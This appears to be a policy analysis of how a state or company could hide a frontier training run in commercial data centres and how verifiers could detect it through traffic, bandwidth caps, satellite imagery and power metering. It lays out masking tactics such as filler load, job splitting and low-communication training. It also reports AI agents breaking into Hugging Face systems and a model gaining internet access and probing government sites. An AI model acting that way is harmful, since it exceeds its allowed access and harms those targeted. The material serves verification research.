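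### Ways to hide the withdrawal

An operator might use capacity that stands idle at night. Anthropic's peak-hour limits and off-peak bonuses show that demand varies over the day, but not by how much. Suppose 30% of the reference fleet is idle for eight hours every night. Averaged over a day, this equals a tenth of the fleet, enough to finish the reference run in 145 days if stopping and restarting took no time. If they took an hour each night, the run would last about 166 days. The operator would also give up whatever it could have earned by selling the idle hours at a discount. A company with customers around the world would have less idle capacity, because their nights fall at different times.

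More efficient models free up chips without making the service worse. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Opus 5.5 had cut the cost of a task to customers by about 40% compared with the previous model. It attributed this to lower prices and better efficiency and said it had preserved its margins, which suggests that each task also needed substantially less computing. If a company divided its million chips as above and all its paid services became 40% more efficient, it could serve the same customers with 108,000 fewer chips. If it used those chips for a covert run, it would give up the business it could otherwise have won with them. A company could also free up chips by giving customers a weaker model under the same name, but anyone can look for this by sending the same test questions every week.

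A company can claim a shortage without any technical preparation. The claim was easy to believe in the spring of 2026 but would have been harder to believe by December, when The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out capacity. The claim also drives customers away. During Anthropic's outages, the software company Retool moved its AI agent to OpenAI's model even though its chief executive preferred Anthropic's.

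The lost income might not be enough to stop a determined operator. The reference run uses 14.5 million chip-days, or about 348 million chip-hours. SpaceX was asking about $5 an hour for the H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100. At that price, the operator would give up about $1.7 billion in rent. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. A company that big could hide the loss among ordinary research costs, but a smaller cloud provider would find it harder to explain to its investors.

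### Splitting a run across accounts and providers

A developer that rents chips can hide the size of a run by dividing it into smaller jobs. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call this compute structuring, by analogy with splitting a large payment to stay below a bank's reporting threshold. The jobs can run in sequence, each continuing from the weights the last one produced, or run at the same time in different accounts and exchange updates. The developer can also make a job look like something other than training. Running the jobs in sequence adds the least overhead, because the training itself hardly changes.

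Seferis and Fist propose that cloud providers measure each job's total computation, its computation per second and the traffic between its machines. The provider would flag a job as possible training if it exceeded any of three thresholds. It would then add together a customer's flagged jobs if they followed one another or exchanged a lot of data, and call for an inspection if their combined computation or rate was too high. Providers would also check customers' identities and share their records, so splitting a training run among several companies would not hide it.

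The limit on computation per second matters most, because splitting a run into consecutive jobs does not change how fast it has to proceed. Seferis and Fist would set the limit low enough that a frontier run staying under it would take three to four years. For the reference run, that limit corresponds to about 10,000 to 13,000 H100 chips. They also argue that disguising a run can add activity but cannot reduce the computation that training needs.

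Their case rests on assumptions and has not been tested on real customers' workloads. They acknowledge that it could fail if developers learned to train frontier models with almost no communication between sites. Their approach also works better for finding an unknown developer than for judging a known one, because a company that serves millions of people will exceed the same thresholds through legitimate use. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* that measuring how much computation a customer uses does not show whether the chips did one large training run, several small ones or inference. It does give the verifier a short list of customers to check, since few have access to enough chips for a frontier run.

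The method also depends on honest providers. Scher and Thiergart consider a harder case, in which a state controls the data centres and could split a large run among several small sites or make training hard to distinguish from inference. Job size is then a poor sign, because the suspected state supplies the records and can list one run as many jobs or as service to customers.

The verifier would have to check what the chips did, and even a true description of a job can leave room for hidden work. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP might take 1.5 × 10²⁵, as Scher and Thiergart point out. An operator that claimed to repeat these calculations but did not could use a third of the computation for something else.

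## Changes in network wiring and traffic

Once the operator has taken chips from other work, it has to connect them well enough for them to train one model together. It may install new cables and switches weeks before the run. Traffic over existing cables changes only when training starts, and an observer needs access to the network to measure the change.

### What training and inference send between machines

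Developers usually speed up training by giving each of many groups of chips a copy of the model and different examples to work on. At the end of each training step, every group sends out its gradients, which are the corrections it has calculated for the model's weights, and receives the average of all the groups' gradients. There is one correction for every weight, so the amount of data exchanged grows with the size of the model. A group that serves customers instead takes in prompts and sends out answers independently of the other groups.

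Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, its gradients come to 1.342 terabytes. A node, meaning here a set of chips that holds a complete copy of the model, sends and receives that amount at every step. If a step takes ten seconds, the traffic is:

2 × 1.342 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 10 seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second

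For inference, they assume a node of 72 chips, each handling 10,000 tokens a second at two bytes per token:

72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes per second

They round the two results to 10¹¹ and 10⁶, so training needs about 100,000 times as much traffic as inference.

Scher and Thiergart found an even larger gap for Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights. A group of 128 chips would need 131 gigabytes a second in each direction for training and 85 kilobytes a second for inference, a ratio of 1.5 million. The training figures in the two estimates are almost the same, but the ratios differ because their older estimate assumes about 310 tokens a second per chip instead of 10,000. The gap narrows as companies learn to serve text faster, but it remains very wide.

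### Whether the operator has to rewire anything

Staff, suppliers and inspectors could notice an operator installing switches and running cable between racks, but satellite images would not show it. The operator needs to do this work only if the chips are poorly connected to each other, and many chips that serve customers are now well connected.

The reason is that companies serving large models increasingly use different machines to read the prompt and to generate the answer. The machine that reads the prompt must send its intermediate results, known as the KV cache, to the other machine before that one can begin. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), a paper from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, calls this arrangement standard for large-scale serving. In its benchmarks, eight chips running the model MiniMax-M2.5 on 32,000-token prompts produced cache data at about 60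 gigabits a second.

Such systems need a fast network. In one serving cluster in the paper, each machine has a connection of 800 gigabits, or 100 gigabytes, a second. The training estimate for Llama is about 8 gigabytes a second on average for every eight chips. Training traffic comes in bursts, and the switches that join different parts of a hall must also carry it, so the real margin is smaller than these averages suggest. But an operator with a cluster like this might not need to lay new cable.

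Some serving capacity is less suitable for training because its network connections are slow. *SmartGen* (2026) notes that rented cloud machines usually offer limited network bandwidth, and connections between buildings are slower than those within them. *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026) gives bandwidths of 50 gigabytes a second between machines in a typical H100 cluster and 12.5 between data centres. An operator whose free chips have slow connections would have to rewire them, move the work elsewhere or train with less communication between chips. A verifier that sees no rewiring therefore learns little unless it already knows how the operator had connected the chips.

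Cache transfers also complicate the comparison of traffic. The table converts the published figures to bytes.

| Work | Group of chips | Traffic across the group's boundary | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, 671 billion weights | one node | 134 GB/s each way | estimate |
| Training, 405 billion weights | 128 | 131 GB/s each way | estimate |
| Reading long prompts, MiniMax-M2.5 | 8 | 7.5 GB/s, one way | benchmark |
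| Reading long prompts for another cluster, newer design | 32 | 1.6 GB/s, one way | model using benchmark data |
| Text inference, 671 billion weights | 72 | 1.4 MB/s | estimate |
| Text inference, 405 billion weights | 128 | 85 kB/s | estimate |

If 128 chips did nothing but read long prompts for MiniMax-M2.5, they would send out about 120 gigabytes a second, nearly as much as the training estimates. A verifier who looked only at volume could mistake this for training, but the traffic patterns differ. Caches flow one way, from the machines that read prompts to the machines that write responses, and their volume varies with customers' requests, while gradients move in both directions between the same groups at every training step. Newer model designs also produce much smaller caches, by a factor of 13 in one of the paper's comparisons, which would make legitimate traffic easier to tell from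 training.

### A test on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a traffic limit on two rented machines, each with two Nvidia A100 chips. A 100-gigabit Ethernet link connected the machines, and a small program on each one reported that machine's traffic every 15 seconds. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights and a smaller model of a different design, and ran inference with a text model, an image generator and a video generator.

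Training traffic between machines averaged about 1 gigabyte a second in one comparison and 2 to 3 in another. Text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation came closest to training, with peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second when the generator received one request every two seconds. Video generation produced less traffic because each clip took so long to compute.

They propose a limit of 1 megabyte a second based on these results. The verifier could use it as an alarm threshold or as a hard cap on the link's traffic. Every inference workload stayed below the limit once it was running, but loading the model onto the chips at the start exceeded it. They suggest that the verifier allow rare bursts, judge traffic over a longer period or have a trusted server check the weights as they are loaded. Loading also moves data in only one direction, which helps distinguish it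 from training.

The limit would need adjusting for a real service. By the paper's own estimate, 72 chips serving the 671-billion-weight model would need 1.4 megabytes a second, which already exceeds the limit. A busier image service might exceed it too.

The experiment was also very small. Converting a tenth of the reference fleet would involve 25,000 times as many chips. The main text model ran on a single machine, so it needed little or no traffic to the other, and the tests left out the KV-cache techniques that commercial services use. The monitoring software ran on machines that the operator would control, which makes the prototype "trivially spoofable", as its designers acknowledge. The results make it very likely that ordinary training stands out on an otherwise quiet link, but they do not provide a false-alarm rate for a commercial data centre.

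### Low-communication training

An operator can reduce the traffic through low-communication training, in which each group of chips trains alone for many steps before the groups combine their results. The best-known method is DiLoCo. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried it, their two machines synchronised once every 500 steps, and total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Traffic between the machines, which had been constant, now came in occasional bursts of 0.15 to 0.20 gigabytes a second with long gaps between them.

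The alarm still worked because those bursts were 150 to 200 times the limit. Readings taken every 15 seconds can miss a short burst, so the prototype also alerts when more than 2 gigabytes cross the link in an hour. A hard cap of 1 megabyte a second would have slowed the run badly, because one update of this small model is 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and would take nearly four and a half hours to send.

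But this was a basic version of the method, and an operator could also compress the updates. Scher and Thiergart assume that the groups synchronise a hundredth as often and that each update is a hundredth of the size. Training the 405-billion-weight Llama model would then need 13.1 megabytes a second for each group of 128 chips. Under a cap of 1 megabyte a second, the run would take about 13 times as long. Under the stricter cap they propose, 1 megabit (an eighth of a megabyte) a second, it would take about 100 times as long.

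If the same ratios held for the reference run, training on a tenth of the fleet would take about five years under the looser cap instead of 145 days. On four tenths of the fleet, it would take about 16 months instead of 36 days, which a patient operator might accept. Under the stricter cap, even the larger conversion would take more than ten years, but that cap would also block the image generator in the four-chip test, whose peaks were more than five times the cap.

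These estimates depend on how well low-communication training works for very large models. The largest published such run is *Covenant-72B* (2026), which trained a model with 72.7 billion weights over the internet. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, puts its size at 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the reference run. The participants compressed their updates by a factor of 146 with negligible loss of quality, and their chips spent 94.5% of the time computing. Large companies are also still working on the method. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version that can mix different chips and keep running when some fail.

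Rahman built a simulator to estimate what happens at larger scales. It assumes sites with no more than 16 H100-equivalents each, the most that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. The cheapest hardware for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs more as the connections between sites get slower:

| Connection speed | Cost of hardware |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | $13 million |
| 100 megabits a second | $31 million |
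| 30 megabits a second | $119 million |
| 10 megabits a second | $2.8 billion |

The cap of 1 megabyte a second equals 8 megabits a second, slightly below the value in the last row. This suggests that a low enough cap is expensive to get around even with the newest methods. But an operator converting a commercial data centre has much larger groups of chips with fast internal links, and the simulated costs rise less steeply for larger sites. The simulator also relies on experiments with models of up to 16 billion weights and no more than 16 copies. Rahman describes its precise results above 10²⁶ FLOP as very uncertain, and the reference run is five times that size.

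The main drawback of this mask for the operator is wasted computation. The longer groups train separately, the more their copies of the model diverge, and averaging the copies loses some of the progress. If half the computation were wasted, the 145-day run would take 290 days. The network traffic would be less conspicuous, but observers would have twice as long to notice every other indicator.

### How a bandwidth cap makes rewiring an alarm

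Without an agreement, new network equipment is poor evidence of a conversion, because companies routinely upgrade their networks and faster links help with serving customers as well as training. If the operator has agreed to cap the speed of links between groups, any link above the cap is a violation, and the verifier does not have to work out what it is for.

Scher and Thiergart propose network equipment with a physical switch that allows either 1 megabit or 400 gigabits a second. Cameras and random inspections would confirm the switch's position and look for extra cables, without revealing any code or customer data. Loading the 405-billion-weight model at the lower speed would take about 75 days, so the operator could switch briefly to the higher speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. Even a radio link of 500 megabits a second might be enough for low-communication training, so they suggest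 metal enclosures that block radio signals. They think states could have this system working in less than two years.

To convert 100,000 chips in groups of 128, the operator would have to reconnect about 780 groups in view of the cameras. An alarm at that stage would give warning time equal to the reconnection period plus the whole training run. The ability to reconnect the groups is a weakness if a state openly abandons the agreement, because restoring the fast links is quick compared with building a data centre.

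Honest operators would have to adapt their services. The 32-chip cluster in *Prefill-as-a-Service* sends caches to another cluster at 1,600 times the looser cap, but its operator could comply by keeping both stages of serving inside one group. In that case study, separate clusters served about 15% more requests at equal cost, so giving them up would be a moderate loss. Companies that generate images would need a higher cap or closer supervision.

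A cap also would not stop training that fits inside a single group, and it might be less effective against reinforcement learning, which exchanges updates less often. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not study reinforcement learning or methods that train only a small part of a model, leaving both for later work.

### Recording what the machines send

A bandwidth cap limits how much data the machines exchange, regardless of content. A network tap is a device on the cable that copies or records the data, so a verifier can later check whether it matches the operator's declared work. Baker and colleagues consider it very difficult to tap the links between individual chips, because those links carry terabytes a second and sit deep inside the hardware. Taps on the links between servers, which carry around 100 gigabytes a second, are easier to fit but reveal less about what each chip is doing.

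The operator would not want a foreign inspector to read its customers' messages or copy its weights. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes that the verifier receive only hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from a piece of data, and any change to the data produces a different string. The operator keeps the data and, if the verifier later challenges a hash, must send the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks the result. The paper proposes placing the tap behind the gateway that decrypts incoming traffic, because most traffic arrives at a data centre encrypted. If the traffic is also encrypted inside the building, the operator would have to save the keys.

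Their device sits on the links between the data centre and the outside world, and is meant to stop the operator from secretly taking out the results of a training run. It would not directly detect the run itself, because the gradients never leave the building, so an alarm might come only when the run had finished. Taps on the internal network could give earlier warning by recording the numbers that chips exchange during the run, provided the verifier checked samples often enough.

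Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that random checks can deter a state that wants to remain undetected, because the verifier needs to catch it only once. The proposed system would use existing components and is meant to cost less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, as much as the hardware it monitors. It would require continuous physical monitoring of the building. Nobody has yet shown the complete system working in a commercial data centre.

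A verifier can learn a lot from network traffic without reading its content. Network switches can record which machines communicate, when, and how much they send. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren et al., 2025) used such records to find training jobs on a cluster of 2,880 chips. One minute of data was enough to identify 19 separate jobs, because the chips in a job communicate only with one another. On a job with 1,024 chips, it also reconstructed the timing of the training steps to within 0.3%.

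This method would be a strong indicator if it worked as well on a mixture of training and serving, but the study tested only training jobs, so it gives no false-alarm rate for inference. The operators in the study were also not trying to hide anything. The method relies on regular exchanges at the end of each training step, which low-communication training makes much rarer. A verifier would need trustworthy records from all the relevant switches, since an operator supplying its own records could leave some out.

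### What an outsider can see between sites

An operator that converts a single large hall can keep all training traffic inside it, so an outside observer can look for that traffic only if the run spans several sites.

New fibre is the most visible sign. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel says that Microsoft signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres. The governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue in the same article that construction on this scale would be easy to track. Rahman cites a study of a training network with 23 large data centres and 4,800 kilometres of cable. Such projects also have ordinary commercial uses, and once the fibre is in place, the data centres can be converted later without further digging.

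An observer who can monitor the cables, such as a telecoms company or an intelligence agency, could usually see the volume, timing and destinations of the traffic but not its contents, which would be encrypted. Synchronised training of the 671-billion-weight model across two sites would send about 1.1 terabits a second in each direction, which would be easy to notice. However, legitimate traffic can be just as heavy. *Prefill-as-a-Service* estimates that a data centre with 10,000 chips could send out 1.8 terabits a second of cached prompts. A large, steady flow in both directions that began soon after customers lost capacity would be more suspicious than high volume alone.

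Low-communication training removes most of that evidence. Rahman finds that small sites could take part in a large run with less bandwidth than an average American household has, and that the operator could make the traffic irregular without slowing the chips. Rahman calls for more research but thinks evaders have the advantage, and has more confidence in chip registries, whistleblowers and inspections than in monitoring internet traffic.

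## Electricity use and heat seen from outside the site

A converted hall still draws electricity and gives off heat, and outsiders can observe both. Satellites photograph the buildings and cooling equipment, thermal cameras show which parts are warm, and utilities record how much power flows in. These methods work best for finding undeclared data centres or tracking the construction of new ones. A conversion is harder to detect because the building is already known and the chips are already installed.

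### What satellite photographs show

In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists examined images of two sites, the first a 100-megawatt data centre that the Emirati company Khazna was building in Ajman. Khazna announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image taken less than three weeks earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the metal framework was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the images showed that the data centre's original opening date, in the third quarter of 2025, was unrealistic.

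The second site was Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, which was already running. The local utility had published the capacities of two of its substations, 8 and 150 megawatts. A third looked about as large as the 150-megawatt one, so the analyst inferred that it could supply the same amount, which agreed with the utility's later announcement. Epoch AI developed a separate method, which involves counting the cooling units and estimating how much power they could support. For Colossus, this gave an estimate of 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

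That range is too wide to reveal a change of 10 or 20% in the site's electricity use. It also reflects what the equipment could do, because a photograph does not show how fast the fans are turning. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that ordinary satellite images are better for monitoring construction than operation. Once a site is finished, the main visible sign of activity is cars in the car park.

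The table compares the kinds of image available. The Landsat figure comes from *High resolution thermal data from space*, a page by SatVu, a British company that sells thermal images.

| Image | Resolution | What an analyst can make out |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2, free | 10 m | the outline of a site and disturbed ground |
| Commercial photograph | 50 cm | substations, generators, cooling towers |
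| Best commercial photograph | under 30 cm | small fans on air-cooled chillers |
| Landsat, thermal | about 100 m | the warmth of a whole building |
| HotSat-2, thermal | 3.5 m | the warmth of separate chillers and substations |

Images may also be too infrequent. The Ajman study used eight images taken over 18 months, with gaps of 13 to 164 days between them. The longest gap exceeded the length of the 145-day reference run. A verifier could buy images more often, for hundreds to thousands of dollars each, but cloud can hide a site for long periods in some regions.

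### What thermal images add

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a thermal image indirectly measures a site's load. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that the company's images can show a data centre starting up days or weeks before the owner announces it. Each image covers 16 square kilometres, enough for a whole campus.

The main published example is a SatVu satellite image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu (2025) said the image revealed "near-real-time activity", with some parts of the site active and others dormant. But Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that the image came from the company's first satellite before its camera failed, and that SatVu had no satellite in orbit when it released the image. The replacement, HotSat-2, launched on 30 March 2026. According to SatVu's *First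 light real insight*, one of HotSat-2's early images showed a Cuban refinery running before anyone had publicly acknowledged the restart.

A data hall is hot both before and after it switches from serving customers to training, unlike a refinery, which goes from cold to hot when it restarts. An observer would therefore have to measure how much heat the hall gives off to notice the switch. This may be difficult with HotSat-2, which records mid-wave infrared. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) points out that measuring the absolute temperature of the sea surface requires two longer wavelengths, and that the satellites with those sensors produce much coarser images. The same limit could affect measurements of roofs and chillers. No independent test has yet shown that observers can distinguish training from inference using thermal images.

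### Finding a site and watching a known one

*How to Catch a GPU* gives the clearest figures on the size of site an outsider can find. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts around the clock and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. One automatic classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below that size.

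Electricity records are less distinctive. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and large hospitals also draw power continuously, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. A utility would notice a new 10-megawatt customer but could not tell from the size of the load that the customer was training AI.

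By the same ratio, the reference fleet of a million chips would draw about 1,000 megawatts, and the verifier would already know its location. In *Are you secretly training AI?*, Cankaya makes a theoretical argument that an operator might hide any single physical sign of a large training site but would struggle to hide all of them together. Those signs are the site's power, cooling and hardware. A conversion leaves the hardware and cooling unchanged, so the verifier has to look for a change in how much power the site uses and when.

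### How much the load would change

The estimate below uses assumed power levels, because a reliable one would need measurements of the same commercial hall doing both kinds of work. Suppose each chip, with its share of the cooling, draws 1 kilowatt at full load. Serving customers takes 70% of that on average, falling to 55% in the quietest hours and rising to 85% in the busiest. Training takes a steady 90%. After some chips switch to training, the remaining customers use the remaining chips as before.

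| Share of fleet converted | Average load | Gap between busiest and quietest hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 700 MW | 300 MW |
| 10% | 720 MW | 270 MW |
| 40% | 780 MW | 180 MW |
| 100% | 900 MW | none |

Converting a tenth of the fleet raises the average load by only 3%, an increase that new chips or a hot week could also cause. Converting four tenths raises it by 11% and makes the daily cycle much flatter.

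The change is much larger if the operator puts all the converted chips in one building with its own meter. The average load of a hall of 100,000 chips would rise from 70 to 90 megawatts, and its daily cycle would disappear. In the busiest hours the load would rise by only 6%, from 85 to 90 megawatts, but in the quietest it would rise by 64%, from 55 to 90. Comparing the quietest hours before and after would therefore be the best way to detect the conversion, whether from utility data or thermal satellite images.

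An outsider needs past readings from the same meter to make this comparison, because estimates based on a site's official capacity are too rough. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) cites modelling in which applying the servers' utilisation to the whole site's capacity overstates its load by 9 to 18 percentage points. That error is larger than the change in the table, where converting 40% of the fleet changes the load by 8 points of capacity.

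The daily cycle may also be weaker than assumed here. *How to Catch a GPU* describes data centres in general as loads that vary little between day and night. Demand for AI services varies over the day, but a company can fill the quiet hours with research or cheap batch jobs. If the converted chips were already doing research training, the conversion might not change the average load or the daily cycle. This is a serious gap for a company like Anthropic, which uses only a minority of its computing to serve customers.

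### What the grid can record

The repeated steps of training should also cause fast swings in the power a site draws from the grid. If each chip draws 1 kilowatt at full load and 30% less while it waits for the others, the load from 100,000 chips would fall and rise by 30 megawatts at every step. This estimate is based on how training works, not on grid measurements.

The site's utility and the regional grid company could record these swings in power use without the site operator's help. A billing meter that averages over 15 minutes would miss them, but grid companies also have instruments at some substations that take many readings a second. The training cadence is harder to detect in such readings when the site operator is trying to hide it.

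Slower changes in power use can be detected without special equipment. When a fault stops a large run, all its chips may go idle within seconds. *Dynamic Stability Assessment of Grid-Connected Data Centers Powered by Small Modular Reactors* (2026) assumes that servers in large data centres draw half their peak power when idle. The paper uses this assumption alongside data from ordinary processors, but if it also holds for AI chips, the hall in the example would drop from 90 megawatts to 50. If the interruption lasted an hour, even billing records would show it. Several such drops in a hall that supposedly serves customers would be suspicious, since customers rarely all stop at once.

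Some drops in electricity use have harmless causes. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* (2026) describes winter weather that disrupted liquid cooling at a Texas campus and took several buildings offline for days. Two buildings there were already running both training and inference, so evidence of training would not have shown a conversion. Geman (2026), in *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts*, reports that when emergencies strain the grid, OpenAI will use less electricity at campuses it develops. A utility knows when those emergencies occur and can discount the drops they cause.

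The electricity records a foreign verifier would need belong to companies in the country under suspicion. If the state is hiding the run, it can order those companies to withhold the readings or supply false ones. An agreement would have to give the verifier direct access to the grid's instruments, or let it install its own.

### OpenAI's training pauses as a test

OpenAI stopped and restarted some of its largest training runs in 2026, which offers a rough test of whether outsiders notice such changes. The first pause followed a July incident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest run. It made the restart of that run public in *Path to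 Astra* (2026).

OpenAI paused training a second time in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* reported the pause after the company announced it. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that training and internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October. The start date in the table is inferred from the pause's 11-day length.

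| Event | Date | Date OpenAI disclosed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pause | after the July incident, exact dates not given | 18 August | unknown |
| Largest run restarts | 28 August | 1 September | 4 days |
| Second pause begins | about 20 September | 25 September | about 5 days |
| Training resumes | 1 October | 23 October | 22 days |

A limited search of the news found no outside observer who detected any of these changes from power, heat or computing markets before OpenAI disclosed them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the news of the October restart to the company, as the other reports do. Even the US government heard about one related delay from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) cites a White House official who said the company had voluntarily told the administration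 that it would postpone its new model, Astra.

The October restart is the closest parallel to a conversion. Training on frontier models ran for 22 days before the public knew about it, about three fifths the length of the 36-day reference run.

Still, this is weak evidence that outside observation fails. Intelligence agencies or utilities may have noticed something and kept quiet. There may also have been little to notice, since Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during the first pause. OpenAI could have given the freed chips other work, and nobody outside knows whether or how far its power use fell. Stopping reinforcement learning may change power use less than stopping other training, because much of reinforcement learning resembles inference. A fair test would need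 the site's own electricity readings for those weeks.

### Masking and what it costs

An operator can prepare for a conversion by giving its chips filler work, so that the load is already high and flat when the run begins. Raising the example hall from 70 to 90 megawatts for a year would take about 175,000 megawatt-hours. At an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour, this would cost about $10.5 million, far less than the $1.7 billion in rent that the operator would give up for the reference run. Filler that was useful research or discounted batch work might pay for itself. A verifier with old enough records would still see the load rise when the filler began, but that could be months before the run.

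The operator could instead make training imitate the daily cycle by pausing part of the run in quiet hours. If the hall draws 50 megawatts when its chips are idle and 90 when they are training, the operator could train only half the time to keep the average at 70. The 145-day run would then take 290 days. Running the chips at lower power might lengthen the run less, because chips usually do more work per unit of energy at lower power. Spreading the run over several buildings would make the change in each building's power use smaller, but it would need fast data connections between them.

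Generators on the site can completely hide a change in its electricity use from the utility, whose meter records only what the site takes from the grid. If the hall needs 20 megawatts more and the site's own turbines supply it, the meter reading doesn't change. Many large sites will have their own generators for ordinary reasons. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene campus, obtained a permit for a 360-megawatt gas plant there in six days. Crusoe later ordered 29 turbines, enough for more than a gigawatt.

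Gas turbines are easier to see than chips. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 turbines at Colossus, where xAI had been offered permits for 15, and the company began removing the extra ones after public complaints. Turbines also burn fuel, which a gas supplier measures, and their exhaust is hot enough that thermal satellites could plausibly detect it. A grid meter misses power generated on site, but a verifier could close most of that gap by metering the generators too.

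An operator could remove both the daily cycle and the fast swings by using filler work or energy storage to keep the whole site's power draw constant. The site would then look like a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine to the utility, and an outsider who had only the total load would have no variation to compare.

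## What a power meter at the data centre can show

A verifier with its own meter at the site can take readings several times a second and look for the repeating pattern that training produces in power draw. Kimpson and colleagues tested this in October 2026. In their scenario, the verifier clamps the meter onto an incoming power cable and chooses how often to take readings. The operator knows exactly how the detector works.

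### The training cadence

A meter outside the building can pick up the training cadence because the chips all pause to communicate at about the same moment, so the whole site's power swings. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modelled this load to study its effect on power grids. In their model, power falls by about 30% during each pause. They took this figure and the timing of the cycle from published measurements, including grid-monitoring reports that link AI data centres to oscillations near one cycle a second. They also note that measurements from the newest data centres are not public.

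The dip may be much deeper than 30%. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new power supply for racks of chips, describes an 80% drop within milliseconds when an H100 starts communicating. A deeper dip would make the cadence easier to detect, but power dips less when chips keep calculating while they communicate.

Meta has seen such swings across an entire data centre. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt site with 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. According to the paper, when one training run occupies most of the chips, the swings can threaten grid stability and may damage the site's own electrical equipment.

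Serving customers (inference) produces no comparable rhythm in power draw. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, the power draw of inference varied more than that of training over the relevant range of frequencies, but its strongest frequency stood out only about a tenth as much. They had to build the inference part of the simulation themselves and have not checked it against measurements.

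A conversion might show up even if it involves only a small part of a site. Suppose one meter covers the whole reference fleet and the operator converts 100,000 chips. At 1 kilowatt per chip, their power swings by the 30 megawatts estimated earlier. Suppose also that the other 900,000 chips serve customers in 9,000 independent groups of 100, and that each group's power fluctuates by 40 kilowatts, the same proportion as in the simulation. Independent fluctuations partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of groups:

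40 kW × √9,000 ≈ 3.8 MW

The training swing is about eight times as large and stays near one frequency. This estimate is rough, and it would be wrong if something made the groups fluctuate together.

### How the detector follows the cadence

Because the cadence drifts, a test for one fixed frequency can lose it. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes:

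1. Cut five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. Calculate the spectrum of each frame, which shows how strongly the power varies at each frequency. Divide the range from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second into 23 narrow bands.
3. Give each band a contrast, which is the natural logarithm of its strength divided by the median strength in that frame.
4. Find the path through the frames, with one band in each, that has the highest score.

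The score rewards a strong signal and penalises a path that jumps around:

score = (total contrast along the path − number of bands moved) / number of frames

For example, a path with an average contrast of 2 that moves by ten bands in total scores 2 − 10/36, or about 1.7. Noise also has a best path, but it scores lower because no slowly changing frequency stays strong for long. One simulated inference trace scored 0.73. The verifier raises an alarm when the score exceeds about 0.91, which happens in 1% of honest five-minute windows.

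In the main test, a single large training run made up 90% of the AI load, and the rest was several small jobs that either trained models or fine-tuned them (trained a finished model further for a particular task). Honest sites ran inference in place of the large run. The detector caught every undisguised run when the cadence was steady or drifted moderately, and 96% when it drifted most. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98% of steady runs, but only 59% with a small drift and 23% with a moderate one.

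The meter does not have to be very fast, but it has to avoid averaging the cadence away.

| Meter | Undisguised runs detected |
|---|---|
| 2 to 20 readings a second, no averaging | nearly all |
| 20 readings a second, each averaged over 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 readings a second, each averaged over 1 second | 32% |
| 1 reading a second, no averaging | 33% |

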